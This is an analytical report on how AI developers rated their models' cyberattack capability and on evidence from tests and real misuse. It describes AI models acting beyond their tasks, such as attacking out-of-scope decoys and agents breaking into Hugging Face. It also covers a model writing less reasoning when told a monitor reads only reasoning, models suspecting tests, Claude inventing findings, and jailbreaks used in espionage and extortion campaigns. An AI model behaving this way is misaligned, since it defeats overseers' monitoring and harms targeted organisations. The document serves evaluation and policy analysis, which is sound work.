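If phase *i* costs *c*ᵢ and a model saves a fraction *s*ᵢ of that, the cost of the whole attack falls by the fraction Σ*c*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ*c*ᵢ. If writing the exploit makes up 30% of the cost of an attack, a model that writes it for free cuts the total by only 30%. The framework in force when Google released the Gemini 2.5 models required a tenfold reduction, so a model would have had to cut the total cost by 90%.

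By the time of Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, Google had replaced the tenfold reduction with its current standard of additional expected harm. The model passed the alert threshold by solving 11 of 12 hard challenges. But it solved none of 13 newer challenges that required several stages of attack, and Google relied largely on these preliminary results to find that the model was below the CCL.

That evidence is decent but not conclusive. The model solved none of the 13 challenges, but it might still solve up to about a fifth of similar ones (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The CCL also concerns help to attackers, and a person who can connect the stages may benefit from a model that performs each stage separately. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some well-defined tasks, such as basic reverse engineering. Google kept its cyber safeguards in place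 as a precaution.

Gemini 3.1 Pro got the same verdict in February 2026, although its cyber abilities had improved. ConductAtlas, a service that analyses AI companies' documents, quotes Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which places the model above the alert threshold but below "the levels of uplift required for the CCL". By then, two more releases had passed the alert threshold without reaching the CCL. Google meant the alert to come early, but it gives little indication of when a model will reach the CCL.

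Google also has a formal category for models when it "cannot rule out" that they have reached a CCL, and it applies safeguards to them. It first put Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in this category for biological and similar weapons, but after more analysis it found that the model was below the CCL.

### Warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic could not make any of the four statements about cyber because its scaling policy had no cyber threshold. Its warnings instead described particular events and abilities. In November 2025, it disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against roughly thirty organisations, and that the agent had done most of the tactical work, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. In April 2026, it described the zero-days that Mythos Preview had found and gave the model only to selected partners.

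Without a threshold, outsiders could not check whether Anthropic was following a rule it had set in advance. Anthropic still restricted Mythos Preview more tightly than OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month with a formal High rating. Having a threshold made OpenAI's decisions easier to predict, but it did not necessarily make them more cautious.

OpenAI warned on 10 December 2025 that it expected its models to keep improving and was planning "as though each new model could reach" High. This was a planning assumption and not quite a prediction, but the Axios headline, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, made it sound more definite. Axios noted that the company had not said when it expected the first such model or what type it would be.

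Before its cyber warning, OpenAI had warned in June 2025 that its models might soon pose a High biological risk, and it gave ChatGPT agent that rating in July. The first model that OpenAI treated as High in cyber came eight weeks after the cyber warning.

The main evidence in OpenAI's warning was the rise in CTF scores from 27% to 76% in three months. The warning proved right, although GPT-5.3-Codex did no better on professional CTFs than the model before it. OpenAI changed its verdict because of the model's results on the other two tests.

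Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the main reason for the warning was the models' ability to work for long periods, which makes brute-force attacks more practical. He added that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily". If so, the ability that worried OpenAI was mostly useful against poorly defended targets, whereas the part of the High threshold that covers whole attacks applies only to attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets.

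### Why OpenAI could not rule out High

OpenAI's argument about GPT-5.3-Codex can be set out in five steps:

1. Past cyber incidents that did severe harm all required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating a whole attack, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery.
2. Professional CTFs test for exploits, the cyber range tests for whole attacks, and CVE-Bench tests for consistency.
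3. A High model would pass all three tests, but a model that passes them may still not be High.
4. GPT-5.3-Codex is the first model to pass all three.
5. OpenAI therefore cannot rule out that the model is High, and should treat it as High.

The history in step 1 covers all the skills attackers needed, but attackers can combine a model's skills with their own. A model with only one of the skills could therefore remove a bottleneck if attackers lack that skill. The High threshold allows for this, because a model can qualify by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, even if it can't run a whole attack. OpenAI found that severe incidents of both kinds had required all three skills, but High is defined by bottlenecks, so a model can reach it without having every skill needed for severe harm.

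Step 3 is therefore too strict. A model could fail the cyber range and still have High capability because of the exploits it can develop. This weakens the earlier verdicts that models were below High because they had failed one of the tests. It doesn't affect the verdict on GPT-5.3-Codex, which passed all of them.

The tests only loosely match the skills they are meant to measure, especially consistency. OpenAI defines consistency to include avoiding discovery, but nobody is watching for intruders in CVE-Bench, and OpenAI's experts consider the benchmark's vulnerabilities relatively straightforward. OpenAI argues that a model that makes fewer errors may better evade systems that look for repeated attempts. That is plausible, but Irregular tested evasion directly and found almost no improvement over GPT-5.2-Codex.

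All three tests are easier than the real skills they stand for, so a pass is weak evidence that a model has those skills. OpenAI's argument is consistent with this, because OpenAI takes a pass to show only that the tests have not ruled out High capability.

Other evidence might still have ruled out High capability. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, and OpenAI marked it as failing the cyber range scenario with intrusion detection. Gemini 3 Pro had shown a similar pattern, doing well on single tasks but solving none of the harder multi-stage ones, and Google had concluded that the model was below its threshold. The thresholds differ, so both companies could be right. But OpenAI reported Irregular's result without explaining why it didn't rule out High capability. The best explanation is that the model might have qualified through its exploits alone, which is hard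 to reconcile with step 1.

Chance may also have affected which model was the first to pass. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short only on consistency. If OpenAI judged consistency by CVE-Bench alone, the pass mark lay between the older model's 87% and the newer one's 90%. If the runs were independent, the standard error of a score in this range is about three percentage points, so repeating the test could easily have changed whether either model passed.

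The decision to treat the model as High is easier to defend than the tests behind it. Safeguards are worthwhile if their cost, including the inconvenience to honest users, is less than the expected loss they would prevent if the model is High, multiplied by the probability that it is. For example, if safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent an expected loss of $1 billion from a High model, they are worthwhile when the chance that the model is High is more than 2%. These figures are invented, but OpenAI's framework concerns harms of hundreds of billions of dollars, so a fairly small probability could justify a lot of caution.

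The same reasoning applies to models that narrowly fail a test. If a score of 90% leaves a real chance that a model is High, a score of 87% probably does too. Google tries to account for this uncertainty with a safety margin when it judges whether a model may have reached a CCL. By this standard, OpenAI had a reasonable case for treating GPT-5.2-Codex as High as well.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model to hit the High category, a less careful description than the system card's. OpenAI limited the release in any case. Paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday programming, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed full access through its API, which would let customers automate the model at scale.

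### The complaint under California law

Five days after the release, Nolan reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking California's Senate Bill 53. The law, which had taken effect in January, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbids misleading statements about whether they do.

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework calls for at High cyber capability. These safeguards protect against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, rather than against hackers.

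OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said it needed these protections only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the system card. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and the company's experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

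The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove this, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already had the world's top scores on tests of autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents, did not find them ambiguous.

OpenAI seems to have applied two standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cyber without definitive evidence that it was, but treated it as falling short on autonomy without a definitive test. OpenAI could answer that the model had passed the cyber tests but not the indirect tests of autonomy, and that difference is real. But OpenAI also wrote, in the cyber section of the same system card, that the model's range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The improvement may not reach the level that triggers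 the safeguards, but it is a reason to want stronger evidence than indirect tests.

A violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars. The California Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the law lets a company choose and change its own safety plan, and only prohibits violating the plan or lying about it. The wording of a High verdict therefore now has legal consequences, because the verdict determines which of the company's promises apply.

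### High from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published on 5 March, repeats the company's February argument almost word for word. GPT-5.4 Thinking was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. It scored slightly lower than GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench and solved 11 of the 15 cyber range scenarios, one fewer than the earlier model, but still met all three pass marks. Keeping the High rating made sense, because such small declines could not rule out a capability that OpenAI had been unable to rule out a month earlier.

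On 23 April, with GPT-5.5, OpenAI began to offer positive evidence that its models had High capability. Its main new test, VulnLMP, was a days-long search for flaws in hardened software. The model found credible memory errors and gained partial control in some cases, which OpenAI called "important evidence that GPT-5.5 has High cybersecurity capability". OpenAI counted the model's failure to build a complete exploit as evidence that it was below Critical.

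VulnLMP only partly supports the High rating. The threshold's exploit condition requires a model to automate both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, and GPT-5.5 did much better at discovery than at exploitation. OpenAI also described the searches as "supervised and redirected over time", so the model may not have done even the discovery entirely by itself.

Irregular, an outside tester, strengthened the case by finding that GPT-5.5 gave significant uplift to novices and moderately skilled attackers, and could even help experts. It believed the model "may remove some existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", which is close to the wording of the High threshold. But it still saw poor operational security as a limit on real attacks. Experts at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), however, saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex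 in finding and exploiting flaws and choosing targets.

GPT-5.5 also solved 14 of the 15 cyber range scenarios, including the one with intrusion detection that OpenAI had marked as a failure for GPT-5.3-Codex. This brought the evidence somewhat closer to covering the "reasonably hardened" targets in the threshold. Together, these results make it more likely than not that GPT-5.5 had High capability, which OpenAI could not show for GPT-5.3-Codex.

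OpenAI then extended the rating to its faster and cheaper models. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (5 May 2026) describes the first Instant model that the company treated as High in cyber. In June, OpenAI gave the rating to all three GPT-5.6 models: Sol (the most capable), Terra (cheaper), and Luna (the cheapest).

### The government's request in June 2026

At the US government's request, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (26 June 2026), the company had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, and it told the government which partners were taking part.

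Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at such short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. It restored international access to the more widely used model on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. A June executive order also set up a process for the government to review frontier models before release. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI called its limited release a temporary measure while it worked with the administration on how to apply the order.

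OpenAI agreed to the request but objected to making such arrangements "the long-term default", because they kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. It said it was cooperating because this seemed the surest way to a broad release within weeks. On 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began, it published the full system card for the release.

OpenAI's High rating cannot by itself explain the government's request, since OpenAI had given the same rating to several models since February. The rating also did not require the restriction, because OpenAI's framework allows it to release a High model widely once it judges the safeguards sufficient. In June, the government was effectively applying a separate standard, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that the government had published no criteria for its action against Anthropic.

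### From "cannot rule out" to "do reach"

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains a much firmer verdict than those of February and March. OpenAI wrote that Terra and Luna, though less capable than Sol, "do reach our High threshold". It kept its less firm wording for Sol, saying that it was "treating" the model as High.

The evidence for Luna does not clearly justify the change. On OpenAI's new, harder set of CTFs, Luna scored above GPT-5.4 but below GPT-5.5. OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out High for GPT-5.4. It had also said that even excellent results on CTFs, CVE-Bench and the cyber range together were not enough to establish High. By July, its tests for High no longer included the cyber range, only CTFs and CVE-Bench. OpenAI was therefore drawing a stronger conclusion from fewer kinds of test, neither of which measures whether a model can carry out a whole attack.

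The verdict may still be right, because Luna could qualify by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. Those two tests do address this, though mostly on prepared challenges and web applications. OpenAI may also have grown more confident after months of experience with High models. But the change in the cards' wording from "cannot rule out" to "do reach" is not a reliable measure of how much the models improved.

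Models labeled High also came to differ widely in ability and safeguards. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios in February, while GPT-5.5 averaged a 26% success rate on the same test in April. OpenAI reported that its cyber safeguards for Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. Users whose harmless requests were blocked could retry them on a less capable model.

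In February, OpenAI held back full API access to its first High model. In August, it released new versions of Sol and Luna to replace GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, and again treated both as High. The update gave free users a new default model for everyday chats.

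## Declaring Critical capability

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, 25 days later, it wrote that Astra met the Critical threshold. Moving from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion had taken OpenAI five months for High capability. It released Astra on 3 September.

### What OpenAI paused

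Before the August announcement, OpenAI had already paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, because its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Astra had played no part in the break-in. Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls, but OpenAI delayed some large reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra for longer. Fortune (2026) described the two-week pause as a pause in new model training, which is broader than OpenAI's own description.

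On 7 August, OpenAI also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical, and kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

OpenAI's framework commits it to halting development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company stopped only the work that lacked the new controls. This is consistent with the commitment if the controls it listed on 7 August were adequate, because it did not firmly conclude that the model was Critical until later. But in February, OpenAI had treated "cannot rule out" as sufficient reason to apply its High safeguards. By the same standard, the August statement should have triggered any halt the framework requires for Critical.

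### Safeguards and blocked uses

OpenAI planned for two dangers. Attackers might use Astra, and Astra might break into systems nobody had asked it to attack. The second could happen inside the company, so OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model, isolated its test environments and monitored all of Astra's tool use. The monitors alert staff who can stop a task. OpenAI also required new models to pass behavioural tests before employees could use them.

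For the public release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more often. On prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Accounts that look risky get stricter refusal rules. A new monitor also checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions.

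Ordinary users could still ask for defensive work such as secure code review, but not for exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI also blocks users outside its trusted access scheme from running large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities. Verified defenders can apply for a less restricted version called Daybreak Blue. The table gives the share of security tasks that OpenAI found each model would complete under the two kinds of access.

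| Task | Sol, standard | Astra, standard | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 2.4% | 90% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | 8% | 7.4% | 66% | 76.9% |

With standard access, Astra completed slightly fewer of these tasks than Sol, so by this measure the public did not get a better hacking tool. But these are tasks a defender might openly request, and an attacker could disguise a request or split it into harmless-looking pieces. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

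### The expert-led tests

The strongest evidence for the verdict came from trials in which OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a widely used, hardened program and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. Astra had the program's source code, working copies of the program, standard tools such as debuggers, and web access. It could also run up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of the task. The specialists supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to give Astra ideas, point it to a promising part of the code, or steer it away from dead ends.

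Astra built an exploit chain against the browser that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened an HTML file. The work took 41 hours, including 12 to adapt the first exploit to the official release. If 64 subagents ran the whole time, their combined work would total about 2,600 hours, more than a person works in a year. The actual total may be much lower, and OpenAI did not report the cost. An attacker with less computing power might need far longer.

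Astra took less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary account to full control of the operating system. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that Astra had combined several vulnerabilities, but the system card, published two days later, says the finished exploit used only one. Either would be a working zero-day exploit, but if one flaw was enough, the system may have had fewer layers of protection to defeat.

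Sandbox Bench, OpenAI's internal test of 22 challenges, covers more targets. Astra succeeded on four of the five challenges involving programs that run other code, five of the fourteen involving programs that read files, and one of the three involving proxies that control which traffic leaves a network. Sol's only success involved a program that runs other code. OpenAI modelled the targets on parts of its own systems, but says that its security does not depend on those parts because further barriers surround them. The test is therefore good evidence that Astra can find zero-days in many kinds of software, but weaker evidence that it can break a complete set of defences.

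### Irregular's results

Irregular's FrontierCyber test uses current commercial products, with no planted flaws or prepared routes. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Irregular breaks the results down by the difficulty it had predicted.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

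The predictions were not very accurate, since Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. But Elite challenges do seem harder. If Astra had a 39% chance of solving each one, it would fail all seven only about 3% of the time.

Irregular describes three of the zero-days. One, in a widely used database program, let Astra run its own code on the server, and it worked on the latest release. Another let an app on an up-to-date phone change or delete text messages that it had permission only to read. The third was in a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

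### The first Critical condition

To meet OpenAI's first condition, a model must work "without human intervention" and produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI does not say which of the two conditions Astra met, but the summary in its *Safety overview* (2026) paraphrases only the first.

The evidence for "functional zero-day exploits" is strong, because Astra's exploits worked and the flaws were new. Astra meets "all severity levels" if the phrase means that the model can exploit both minor and severe flaws, because its results range from altering text messages to taking over a computer through its browser. If the phrase means that the model can exploit every flaw it finds, Astra falls well short, as probably any model would.

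"Hardened" is more difficult to judge because the testers seem to disagree. OpenAI reported a complete attack on a browser's official release, while Irregular reported no success against any fully hardened target. Both could be right, since OpenAI gave Astra web access and dozens of subagents, while Irregular kept it off the public internet. Irregular may also have a stricter standard, but it does not define "fully hardened", and OpenAI has not named the browser or published its configuration. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Astra would have passed Irregular's test with OpenAI's resources, or whether OpenAI's targets were fully hardened by Irregular's standard.

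OpenAI's trials give two clear successes against hardened targets, which is not "many". But "many" refers to a number of systems, not a proportion, so a model could meet the condition with a fairly low success rate. Two successes in two attempts are consistent with a true rate as low as 16%. If a few hundred widely used programs are comparably hardened, 16% of them would still be dozens. Even if Astra also failed on eight targets that OpenAI did not report, the observed rate would be 20%. The inference from two targets to many depends more on whether the two were typical. Browsers and operating systems have unusually good defences, which helps OpenAI's case, but their code and past flaws are also unusually well documented, which may make them easier for a model to attack.

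The evidence is thinnest for "critical systems", if the term covers more than the software that critical services run on. OpenAI's scenarios for catastrophic harm include disrupted industrial controls and a major intrusion into the international financial system, but its public evidence includes no attack on either kind of system.

Astra seems to have met the "without human intervention" condition. The specialists told it to switch to the official browser release, but a real attacker would have started with that version, so the instruction gave the model no useful knowledge. OpenAI's public summary uses a looser phrase, "without a person guiding each step", which would also cover a model that needed occasional guidance.

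Astra probably meets the first condition for widely used commercial software, but the published evidence doesn't establish that it does so for specialised critical equipment.

### The second Critical condition

A model meets the second condition if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. In September the evidence that Astra could do this was weak. The expert-led trials covered only single programs. Astra averaged 59% on the multi-stage scenarios in CyScenarioBench, but this did not show that it could defeat a hardened network.

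Better evidence came on 1 December from a new cyber range called Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the Cyber and Autonomous Systems team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the range as a company network whose designers had considered likely attacks and reviewed its security. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no planted route to the goal, so a model had to find weaknesses that the designers had missed.

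GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version released in November, succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

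These results nearly meet the second condition, because the models found a way through a better-protected network without human help. But Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. If Sol had the same advantage, the error alone can't explain the newer models' success, though it may have made their attacks easier. It is also unclear whether a new route through a network counts as a "novel strategy", since an attacker can find one by combining familiar methods. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the models could compromise "a more secure network", which is less than OpenAI's condition requires.

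### Why OpenAI could release a Critical model

OpenAI's levels describe only capability, so the company can release a model rated Critical only if it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its Safety Advisory Group recommended finding that they did, and the company's leadership agreed. Both relied on an internal report that the public can read only in summary.

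The argument for release is that the public does not get the abilities that led to the rating. OpenAI and four outside companies tried to get past the safeguards. The outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, even though they could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's own searches found new ways to get help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. These results are fairly good evidence that the safeguards would stop casual misuse, but weaker evidence that they would stop a patient, well-funded group, which could keep looking for jailbreaks for months after the release.

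The safeguards against the model's own unauthorised actions have clearer limits. OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes, because the monitor runs alongside Astra instead of approving each action first. For some requests through OpenAI's programming interface, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot pause the work. In one test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy and told it that a monitor was reading only its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and some successful attacks contained none. A monitor that also saw the model's actions caught every attack.

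OpenAI's main answer is that Astra behaves better than Sol. In simulated hacking tests with a decoy placed outside the assigned task, Sol attacked the decoy 56% of the time and Astra never did. Socket objects that OpenAI's launch announcement left out independent findings that undercut this claim. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra "pretty misaligned" and expects that monitoring a model's written reasoning has, or soon will have, "little value where it matters". He accepts that monitors which also see a model's actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

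The disagreement is partly about what the good test results mean. The decoy results should carry over to real use if Astra behaves well because it has learned to respect limits, but they may not if it behaves well because it recognises tests. OpenAI found signs in Astra's reasoning that it suspected a test in about 9% of a large set of simulated coding tasks, compared with less than 3% for Sol. This is a reason to give the decoy results less weight, but it does not show that Astra would misbehave elsewhere.

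### Verdicts on later models

OpenAI has since given the Critical rating to three more models.

| Model | Date | OpenAI's cyber verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | High, below Critical |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November 2026 | Critical |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | Critical |

GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative to Astra, solved one of the 22 Sandbox Bench challenges. It scored 5.5% on OpenAI's private set of recent browser-engine flaws, compared with 31.5% for Astra (which OpenAI first reported as 39.0%). OpenAI relied on automated tests to place GPT-6 Sol below Critical and reported no expert-led trials of it. Relying on automated tests is reasonable when the gap is this wide, but it would be risky for a model that scored closer to Astra.

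GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra for security work, available at first only to selected customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model turned 948 Linux vulnerabilities into working exploits, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same tools. The model also found 81 new flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. These figures show how thoroughly it can search two important programs, but they add little evidence about how many different hardened systems it can break.

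Sol became the second line of models to be rated Critical, eight weeks after GPT-6 Sol had fallen short of that rating. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also reports that both new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and that OpenAI adjusted their refusal rules in response. Resistance to jailbreaks was one of the safeguards that had justified the first Critical-rated release.

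Other developers' conclusions are hard to compare with OpenAI's, even though the terms are similar. Google's only formal cyber threshold above its alert level is the Critical Capability Level. It is based on how much expected harm a model adds, so a model could reach it without meeting OpenAI's definition of Critical. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below that level in February 2026, but cyber abilities have advanced too much since then for that result to be a guide to Gemini 4.

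Anthropic's scaling policy has no cyber threshold, so even a very strong result from Claude Mythos 5.2 would not produce a verdict equivalent to Critical. The lack of such a label is therefore weak evidence about a model's ability. Mythos Preview was arguably a borderline case for Critical five months before Astra, because it found zero-days in major operating systems and browsers. Researchers helped with some of the browser exploits, however, which might have counted against it under OpenAI's definition. AISI plans to run Zero Energy on other developers' models, which would allow a more direct comparison than the companies' own labels.

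## Evidence from real attacks and test incidents

Developers base their conclusions mainly on tests, but by late 2026 there was also a good deal of evidence from real computer systems. Some came from attackers who used the models, and some from models that broke into outside companies while developers were testing them.

### How developers investigate misuse

A threat intelligence report usually begins with a suspicious account. Developers find these accounts through tips and through classifiers, which are programs that automatically flag harmful requests. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes one such tip. Microsoft, which tracked more than 300 hacking groups and other attackers, noticed activity from computers it had already linked to some of them. It passed the details to OpenAI, which could then look for matching accounts.

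Investigators study what the account holders asked for and try to identify them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The users wrote in Chinese and targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, which fitted the interests of Chinese intelligence. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the suspects had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals. After investigating, the developer bans the accounts, shares what it has learned with other companies, and publishes some of the cases.

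These investigations are good evidence that attackers use a model. They are also evidence of the model's capability if the developer can see the commands it ran on a victim's network and the results. They rarely measure uplift because they include no comparison group.

### From small tasks to data extortion

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported on five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups mostly used OpenAI's models to translate, look up public information, fix errors in code and write simple scripts. The Russian group used them to research satellites and radar, and the North Korean group to draft material probably meant for phishing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) concluded that the company's models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for such work. Microsoft had seen no significant attacks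 that used the models.

The cases are consistent with OpenAI's conclusion about GPT-4 but support it only weakly. Microsoft thought several of the groups were still exploring what the technology could do, and people often start with simple tasks when they try a new tool. A group planning a more serious use also had reason to avoid a service that an American company monitored.

By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks engaged in activities including hacking, scams and propaganda, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). But the company found that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods and had not gained new offensive abilities. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that the malware attackers built with OpenAI's models included basic prototypes of low to middling quality.

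Most of the case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) are scams or covert influence operations, and none is labelled as a network intrusion. OpenAI had begun treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity that same month, a rating of the model's ability rather than of observed misuse.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group reached much the same view as OpenAI in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025). It found that hackers worked faster with Gemini but saw no sign that they had developed new capabilities. In November 2025, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described malware that queries a language model while it runs, a new technique that may still be less effective than ordinary malware.

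Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a model doing much more of an attacker's work. A criminal had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal organisations' data and demand money to keep it private. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

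Claude searched for vulnerable systems, helped during live break-ins and sorted the stolen data. It also read victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic did not estimate Claude's share of the work, report its mistakes, or say whether anybody paid.

Anthropic has given inconsistent accounts of how independently Claude worked. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, as saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, Anthropic wrote that people had "remained very much in the loop directing operations" in the same case. The later account seems more accurate, because the August report describes Claude giving the criminal guidance during the break-ins.

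Klein also said that one person had done what would once have needed a team, but Anthropic had no comparison to support this claim of uplift. The August report's best evidence of uplift concerns fraud. North Korean workers who had got remote programming jobs under false pretences seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without Claude, so they probably could not have kept the jobs without it or a similar model.

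### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code to attack roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* puts the number at four.

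Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Klein gave some of the reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese hackers, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The group also worked office hours and appeared to take a Chinese holiday off. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman responded that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

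Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign to approve important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to exploitation. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

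That percentage leaves out the software framework that gave Claude its tasks and connected it to hacking tools. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the framework and that it was the hardest part of the system. As a hypothetical example, suppose the attacks took 1,000 hours of work, Claude did 900 of them, and people spent another 500 hours building the framework. Counting the framework would lower Claude's share from 90% to 60%. The group could reuse the framework, though, which would spread those 500 hours over more attacks.

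Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery. This slowed the attackers, who had to check everything it claimed to have found. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The report drew a lot of criticism, much of it about missing evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other organisations recognise an attack. He added that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. The Stack contrasted the report with one from the security company Volexity, which a month earlier had described a group with suspected Chinese links and published indicators of compromise for it.

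Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs but did not want to make them public. For those with access, this answers the complaint that defenders got nothing useful, but it does not help outsiders check Anthropic's account.

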